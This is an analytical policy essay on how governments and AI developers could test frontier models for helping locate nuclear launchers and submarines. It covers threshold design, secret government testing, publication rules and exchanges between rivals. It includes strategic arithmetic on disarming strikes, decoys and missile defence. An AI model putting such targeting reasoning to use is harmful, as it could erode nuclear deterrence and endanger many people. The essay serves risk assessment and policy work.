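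Evaluators can't simply copy thresholds from other fields. Moving from 0.90 to 0.99 cuts the average number of survivors from ten to one, which might transform a crisis. But the gain of nine percentage points would fall just short of the 10% of the range that Gupta and colleagues require. Vaccaro and colleagues measure uplift as performance with the model divided by performance without it, which would be 1.1 here, and suggest designing trials to detect effects such as a fivefold gain.

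A model that raised the chance from 0.01 to 0.11 would pass both tests, with a gain of ten points and a ratio of 11, but 89 of 100 launchers would still escape. For strategic target-tracking, testers should therefore measure the share of targets the attacker misses. If that share falls from 10% to 1%, the number of surviving targets also falls tenfold.

Very low miss rates are hard to measure. If a system located 100 launchers out of 100 in a test, its true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 3%, which would leave three survivors on average in a real attack on 100 launchers. To be 95% confident that the system misses fewer than one in 1,000, testers, like an attacker, would need about 3,000 attempts in a row without a miss.

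The required accuracy also depends on the size of the force. Britain may have only one submarine on patrol, and an attacker with a 90% chance of locating it would have a 90% chance of preventing retaliation from the sea. A threshold of 0.999, chosen to protect 100 launchers, would be far too high to protect Britain. But missing a submarine is much worse for the attacker than missing a truck. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that one surviving submarine would probably be enough to deny the attacker any meaningful victory.

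Missile defence lowers the tracking accuracy an attacker needs. Suppose ten launchers escape the attack and each fires one missile with one warhead. The attacker fires four interceptors at each missile, and each interceptor has a 55% chance of success, as Pimpale assumes. If the interceptors succeed or fail independently, the attacker has about a 66% chance of stopping all ten warheads. If each missile also releases one convincing decoy, the attacker must divide the same 40 interceptors among 20 objects, and the chance drops to about 10%. A tracking threshold that ignores missile defence could therefore be too high or too low.

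### When the misses come together

The table treats the chance of missing each launcher as independent. In practice, launchers from the same unit use the same nets, roads and radio rules, so an attacker who finds one may find them all.

Suppose that the 100 launchers belong to ten units, and that the attacker has a 90% chance of finding each unit and everything in it. Each launcher still has a 90% chance of being found, and ten still escape on average. But the chance that all 100 are found is now about 35%, compared with 1 in 38,000 when the launchers were independent. If all 100 relied on a single method of hiding, that chance would be 90%.

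The same clustering makes failure much worse for the attacker. If all 100 launchers relied on a single method of hiding, there would be a 10% chance that all of them survived. An attacker could not predict the outcome, especially if the defender was saving a new disguise for wartime. An average score does not show this difference, so testers would need to report whether a model's misses were scattered or clustered.

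A defender can also use this arithmetic. Hiding launchers in several different ways gives better protection against a complete disarming strike than hiding them all in the same way, even if no single method improves.

### Where fear begins

The country that owns the launchers is likely to worry long before its rival is ready to attack. Wu (2013), in *Certainty of Uncertainty*, quotes a rule from Denis Healey, a former British defence secretary, that a 5% chance of American retaliation was enough to deter the Soviet Union, but reassuring America's European allies took a 95% chance.

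Healey's percentages described America's willingness to retaliate, but they can also be applied to the survival of the 100 launchers. An attacker is deterred as long as there is a 5% chance that at least one launcher escapes, which remains true until the attacker can locate each launcher with a probability of about 0.9995. A nervous defender wants a 95% chance that at least one escapes, and loses that assurance when the probability of locating each launcher reaches about 0.97. If the defender wants to be 95% sure of having at least ten launchers left, the limit is about 0.85.

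Uncertainty lowers the level further. Suppose the defender's leaders think their rival can probably locate only half their launchers, but see a 20% chance that it has a secret system with an accuracy of 99.9%. They would put the chance of losing every launcher at about 18%. Their average estimate of the rival's accuracy is only 60%, and if they were certain of that figure, they would have almost no reason to fear a disarming strike.

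China's history partly supports the idea that attackers and defenders use different standards. Wu finds that the United States and the Soviet Union believed China could retaliate from the mid-1970s, when it had about 25 mobile missiles that took four hours to prepare. China's leaders did not become confident of this until the mid-1980s, because they knew their forces still needed outside technicians to launch. Wu considers this gap stabilizing, since each side assumed the worst about the other's missiles and held back. Assuming the worst about a rival's sensors could have the opposite effect and make the defender more willing to fire early.

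The same history is also a reason not to exaggerate the fear. China lived for decades with a force that might well not have survived an attack, and Wu concluded from later modelling that China's standard for effective deterrence was very low. A threshold based on the most anxious government imaginable would have been too strict for China in that period. It is less clear whether China's leaders are as relaxed today, given how much their military researchers now write about American AI.

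### Three kinds of threshold

A developer could set a fixed capability threshold, use an early-warning indicator that triggers expert review, or limit how much a model adds to what states can already do. No developer has published a threshold of any kind for strategic target-tracking. The table below therefore applies arguments about other dangers to this one, and nobody has tested it.

| Threshold | What it would catch | What it would miss | What it would cost |
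|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed capability level | Steady progress over many releases | New methods outside the test, and rivals' fears | Little to run, but a badly chosen level could block useful models |
| Early-warning indicator and expert review | Sudden jumps and unexpected uses | Progress that leaves the indicator unchanged | Experts' time, and some false alarms |
| Limit on marginal change | A model that clearly beats existing tools | Many small gains that add up | Trials with skilled analysts and the best existing systems |

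A fixed level is the hardest threshold for a developer to argue its way around. Koessler and colleagues consider this an important benefit of setting risk limits in advance, because companies have strong reasons to call a risk acceptable once they have a model to sell. But someone has to choose the level, and the survival arithmetic gives no single answer. The level could be 0.85 for an anxious defender with 100 launchers or 0.999 for an ambitious attacker, and nobody knows what score on a public test corresponds to either. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) similarly criticizes capability thresholds in general for often neglecting outside conditions that affect the risk. For launchers, those conditions include how many there are and how well their crews hide them.

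A limit on marginal change excludes what a detector could already do without the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies this reasoning to downloadable models, and considers the added risk minimal when a model only repeats what is already cheap and easy to get. Choosing what to compare the model with is difficult. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, lists several possibilities, including human performance, an earlier state of the world and the company's own previous model. It says marginal risk is generally easier to measure than total risk, but that is probably untrue for strategic target-tracking, because the most relevant comparison is with classified systems.

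Comparing each model only with the one before it would be especially risky. Suppose five successive releases each raise the chance of locating a launcher by 1.8 percentage points, starting from 0.90. All five would pass under a rule that allowed gains of up to two points, although together they would reduce the average number of surviving launchers from ten to one. The last release alone would reduce it from 2.8 to one. Ziosi and colleagues warn of this "boiling frog" problem, and *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers are inconsistent about whether their baseline includes existing AI. A fixed baseline, such as the 2021 tools that OpenAI suggests, would show the total change.

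A test used as an early-warning indicator can meet a lower standard, because it only has to show when experts should look more closely. Microsoft already uses this approach for other dangers. According to its framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the company watches for "leading indicators of high-risk capabilities" and does a deeper assessment when it sees them. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a similar approach for uplift. Because trials with people can take months, the researchers would use past trials to predict uplift from scores on cheap benchmarks, and run a new trial when the prediction crosses a set level.

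Such a prediction needs data from past trials, and tracking has none that outsiders can use. For now, people would have to choose the indicators by judgement. A sharp fall in missed targets would be one reason for a review, and so would a general model that substantially improved a specialised detector. Neither would prove that a nuclear force was in danger. A model that helped invent a new way of processing sonar data should probably trigger a review even if every tracking score stayed the same.

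Vaccaro and colleagues argue that in safety research, missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm, and that testers should set their statistical standards accordingly. This is right for a private review, where a false alarm takes up a few weeks of some experts' time. It is less clearly right for a public announcement, which could cause alarm abroad even if the experts later dismissed the result.

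An indicator with expert review is therefore the most defensible choice today, mainly because it doesn't require more precision than the tests have. But a developer could hold a review and then do nothing. To prevent that, the developer could commit in advance to a deadline, and to delaying release if the experts have not reached a conclusion by then. It could also keep every result on one fixed scale, so that reviewers see the total change as well as the latest step. A fixed threshold would become more useful if a government checked the public tests against its own data and found that they predicted something about real launchers.

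## Who could run such tests, and what could be published

AI developers have the models, including versions that almost never refuse a request. A few governments have data on real nuclear forces and know what their own classified systems can do. Measuring destabilizing uplift requires both the models and this information, but each side has good reasons not to share everything with the other.

### Testing without sharing secrets

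The closest precedent is Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Energy Department agency responsible for the country's nuclear warheads. That work concerned people who might use Claude to build a nuclear weapon, but it raised the same secrecy problem. The NNSA had to protect classified information about weapons, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations.

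The NNSA began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top-secret environment. After a year of tests, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list, in a form the company's staff could see, of signs that a conversation might be about developing a weapon. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier that labels conversations as concerning or benign. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the company generated more than 300 artificial prompts to test the classifier without using real conversations. The NNSA checked whether the labels were right.

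Anthropic published the results but not the list. The classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts, flagged none of the benign ones, and classified 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were concerning and only about 80 were benign. A classifier with a true false-alarm rate of almost 4% could plausibly flag none of 80 benign prompts. In real use, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East, but a further step that reviewed several flagged conversations together recognized them as harmless.

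Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, called Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help build a bomb "security theater". She argued that Anthropic's classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. Her objection is much weaker for strategic target-tracking, because a state would supply its own secret data and the model would only have to analyse it.

A government could adapt the NNSA's method by writing artificial tracking cases that resemble real ones, letting the developer run them, and keeping the answers to itself. Artificial cases would lose some realism. The Federation of American Scientists memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* argues that AI needs testing on data relevant to its actual use, which could include highly sensitive military information. The government could run the same model on real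 cases in a secure facility to find out how much the artificial ones leave out.

Even a yes-or-no answer from the government could reveal how capable a classified system is. Suppose an agency tells a developer only whether each model beats the agency's classified system. The developer submits five models that scored 50, 55, 60, 65 and 70 on its own test, and only the last two beat it. The developer now knows that the classified system is roughly as good as a model scoring between 60 and 65. To prevent this, the agency would have to answer rarely, or recommend a safeguard without explaining why.

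A government could also test models against its own forces, whose positions it already knows. A navy could check whether a model can infer anything useful about its submarines from data that an enemy could plausibly obtain. *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 32 experts and highlights attacks on the people responsible for nuclear forces, which AI and commercial data make easier. Testing models against its own submarines might have alerted the French navy to its crews' fitness records before Le Monde's journalists found them.

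The United States could respond to a bad result by hiding its forces better, which is a great advantage of testing models against them. But the test would be a poor guide to other countries' forces. The United States has no nuclear missiles on trucks, and a test against its quiet submarines wouldn't show how easily a model could help find China's noisier ones.

### What the US government tests now

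The US government already reviews some models before release, but its formal programme covers only hacking. The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2 June 2026) directed officials to develop a classified benchmark for cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers of these models can voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners. The order does not authorize mandatory licensing.

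An earlier draft proposed 90 days, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). The article also quotes Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, complaining that a company can decline the program but not the label, and can't see or contest the benchmark.

The government has kept the benchmark secret and also classified the threshold. The voluntary framework is unclassified, but The Next Web reported in August that the White House would not publish it. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called that decision "baffling". In September the administration reached an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for records, but later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's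 *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

These reviews can still have large consequences. Forlini reports that in June the government put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market until the company strengthened their security. The government also worked closely with OpenAI before the July release of GPT-5.6. So officials could probably act quickly on a worrying tracking result, even though the testing programme is voluntary.

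The main civilian tester, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, is in a weaker position. Before the June order, when it was called CAISI, it already had voluntary agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to CPO Magazine. It has since stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News' website. It has no permanent leader and now reports informally to a White House office. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

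| Programme | Who held the sensitive data | What it published | What it withheld | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNSA tests of Claude | The NNSA and Anthropic, separately | How they built the classifier, and its accuracy | The warning signs and the detailed test results | Under review after a dispute in February 2026 |
| NSA cyber benchmark | The NSA | The executive order | The benchmark, threshold and framework | Framework complete, but still secret |
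| Commerce Department centre | The centre and the developers | Reports on some models, until it stopped | Its more recent research | Acting director, no public reports |

President Trump put the NNSA's work with Anthropic in doubt when he ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Salem reports in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that the Energy Department responded by reviewing all its contracts and uses of that technology. It is unclear whether the testing continued. A partnership that depends on goodwill can end over an unrelated dispute, which would be a serious weakness in a programme meant to test every new generation of models.

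None of these programmes is known to cover strategic target-tracking. The NNSA leads some of the government's testing of frontier models, focusing on nuclear and radiological risk, but its expertise is in warheads. The people who know how well the United States can follow foreign submarines and launchers work mainly for the navy and the intelligence agencies. They would have to take part, and developers would have to learn enough about nuclear strategy to understand their answers. After a week in Silicon Valley with nuclear-policy professionals, Murphy wrote in *Two Black Boxes* that AI developers and nuclear policymakers urgently need to learn more about each other's fields.

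### Tests that could build the capability

A realistic test of target-tracking could produce the system the testers fear. The danger is greatest when the test measures how well a model helps with research. If the model invents a better way to process sonar data during the test, the testers will have that method.

Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), three researchers at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, think governments have to take this risk. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, they write that no theory predicts what 100,000 AI agents on a supercomputer could discover, and that "without trying ourselves it is not possible to know." Their examples of suitable problems include finding new methods for identifying undersea vehicles.

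Their argument rests on the low cost of failed attempts. In an example from code-breaking, they estimate that a team of half a dozen experts might spend a year and about a million dollars on one promising idea, while AI agents could generate and test a thousand algorithms for a few hundred dollars. Making a great many attempts might then be worthwhile even if each had a tiny chance of success.

This works only when checking an answer is also easy. Anyone can check a proposed factorization by multiplying the factors, but checking a new way to identify submarines requires a trial at sea or recordings that navies guard closely. The most informative research test is therefore one that only a military could run, and the military would keep whatever the model invented. Generous and colleagues openly propose a computing facility that would examine threats and develop new defence capabilities.

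They also point out that warning about a class of threats is often easier than working out how to create one, which supports a more cautious approach. Testers could therefore use harmless stand-in problems and stop once a model had clearly become much better at research.

Tests of analysis are easier to contain because they can use artificial or outdated cases, which don't reveal current positions. But the software around the model could still be dangerous. If it is too weak, testers might underestimate what a state could achieve, but a version strong enough to avoid that might become a working tracking system as soon as somebody connected it to live data. Testers could reduce this risk by starting with cheap, unrealistic tests, which would be enough for most models, and building a more realistic set-up only when the results justified it.

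### What to publish and what to withhold

A published warning could frighten a rival, but keeping it secret could help the tester's own military and leave everyone else uninformed. For other dangers, developers already partly address this problem by publishing edited reports. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), for example, leaves out details that could help people planning an attack.

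Removing technical details from a published evaluation works well against a terrorist who wants to copy a method, but it does much less to calm a rival government, which would find the conclusion itself alarming. If an American agency announced that a model greatly improved the tracking of mobile launchers, withholding the technical pages would do little to reassure Beijing and might make the finding seem more serious.

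To keep its silence from giving away a result, the agency would have to follow the same publication rule whatever it found. If it issued a reassuring summary for each of nine models and then said nothing about the tenth, foreign governments would probably guess that it had found something worrying. It might instead always publish the date of the test, the general kind of task, and who reviewed the result, but never the score.

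That would give the public much less than a full report, but more than the White House has released about its framework for cyber testing. A government can reveal who sets a threshold, who can object and how long a review may take without revealing what any model can find. Publishing these rules would let outsiders see whether an agency had ignored its own procedure, but not whether it had judged a particular model correctly.

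Public proxy tests can be more open. On 3 December, the data company Scale AI and CSIS released a benchmark of how models answer nuclear-policy questions, described in Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026). It tests the advice a model gives, so its scores don't show whether the model can find a launcher. Tests on holiday photos and civilian satellite images are also safe to publish because they reveal so little about nuclear forces, but this limits their usefulness.

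Results that show how a model fails are the hardest to decide whether to share. A country that knew its decoys worked would have less reason to put its missiles on alert, so telling it could make a crisis safer. But the same information would show an attacker what to fix. The tester's own military would also object if it used similar software and didn't want a rival to know the software's weaknesses.

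### Testers who want to use the results

The NSA's role in cyber testing shows how a tester can come to want the capability it tests for. The agency decides which models are dangerously good at hacking. In June, Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* summarized a Financial Times report that the agency was also using Anthropic's Mythos to hack, with about half a dozen of the company's engineers working inside the agency. The Financial Times's sources did not know whether those engineers were helping with active operations.

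The NSA's conflict of interest is more likely to affect what happens after a test than how honestly the agency scores the model. People who use a tool for difficult work may also understand it better than anyone else. But if the NSA found that a model could help follow Chinese launchers, it would have equally good reasons to keep the model from other countries and to keep it for itself. It could do both by telling the developer to restrict public access, which would leave the capability with the user that China fears most.

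The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard for cyber capability and judges models against it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors, with government agencies still making the final decision. These centres have secure facilities and don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Their review would probably catch some technical mistakes.

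The proposal suits cyber testing better than target-tracking. The centres work under contracts with the Defense Department, so they are more independent of AI companies than of the military. A tracking programme would also need a reviewer, perhaps in the State Department, to consider how a rival might react, and a requirement to report serious findings to the congressional committees that oversee intelligence. Neither would remove the conflict of interest, but someone outside the military would at least know the capability existed.

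An ally such as Britain might also be a useful tester. Britain may have only one missile submarine on patrol, so it has a strong interest in learning early if submarine detection is improving. But it also benefits when the United States can track Russian submarines, and might not want to publish a finding that led to restrictions on that work.

Developers also have conflicts of interest. A company that wants a government's business may be reluctant to tell that government that a use it values is dangerous. In describing its partnership with the Energy Department, for example, Anthropic lists the nuclear classifier among past projects and proposes wider use of Claude in the department's research.

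### Users that a developer cannot stop

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that a developer's rules may do little to constrain a determined government. Fortune (2026) reports that the company refused to let users deploy Claude for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Pentagon said it wasn't interested in such uses and would act lawfully, but it insisted on access without limitations (Associated Press, in TribLive). After its deal with Anthropic ended, the Pentagon signed agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*.

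The government also did not stop using Anthropic's models entirely. In April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the NSA was using Mythos despite the ban. A safeguard against target-tracking that applied to only one company would probably fail in the same way, since a military could find another supplier or negotiate an exception. Common rules across American developers would be harder to avoid, but they would need the support of the government, which is one of the customers they would restrict.

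The limit is firmer for open-weight models, because a developer can't recall them or monitor their use once they are released. Generous and colleagues also point out that the United States can't control what other countries release.

Testing would still be useful, because a government can download and test the same models as its rivals to learn what they have gained. It can also use a closed model as a preview of what will soon be freely available. Suppose a government gets access to a closed model a month before release, and an equally capable downloadable model appears six months after the release. The government would have seven months' warning, which is enough time for a missile force to change its routines and camouflage, but not for a navy to build a quieter submarine.

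The value of the warning therefore depends on whether the defender receives it and can respond. If only the United States learns that a model threatens mobile launchers, the countries that own those launchers can't use the seven months.

### Exchanging results with a rival

Rivals could give each other warning by agreeing in advance on a few indicators and exchanging them. Generous and colleagues recommend "confidence-building measures" covering what military AI systems can do and where they are in use. They call such measures imperfect and don't set out a particular scheme, so the last row of the comparison below is largely speculative.

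| Arrangement | Who would learn what | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy tests by developers | The developer, and the public if it publishes, would learn how models compare on safe tasks | Delayed release, more safeguards, or a request for a government test |
| Classified tests by a government | That government would learn whether a model beats its own systems, while the developer might learn only what to do about it | Restricted access, better protection for its own forces, or military use of the model |
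| Indicators exchanged between rivals | Both governments would learn a few agreed facts about progress | Questions, time to adapt, or talks before either side changes its alert level |

Simple assurances would achieve very little. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 20% chance that the United States has an AI system that can find their launchers, and an American official then denies it. A United States without the system would always deny having it, and one with the system would deny it 95% of the time. After the denial, the Chinese officials should still put the chance at

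(0.20 × 0.95) ÷ (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 1) ≈ 19%

An indicator can change a rival's mind only if the rival can check it. Open-weight models help because American and Chinese laboratories could download the same one, run the same harmless test on it, and compare scores. Neither would have to reveal a classified sensor or a closed model, and either could easily expose a false score. The two governments might at least agree on what general models can do with public data.

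The choice of indicators could still reveal secrets. If China asked to test whether models can spot vehicles entering tunnels, American analysts might conclude that China was worried about its tunnels. The governments would probably have to choose broad tasks that neither side considered sensitive, which would make the results less informative about nuclear forces.

A notice that a new model had triggered a review might prompt a useful conversation in calm times, but it could look like a threat during a crisis. The governments would do better to set up the exchange while relations were calm and send reports on fixed dates, so that the arrival of a report would not suggest that something had changed.
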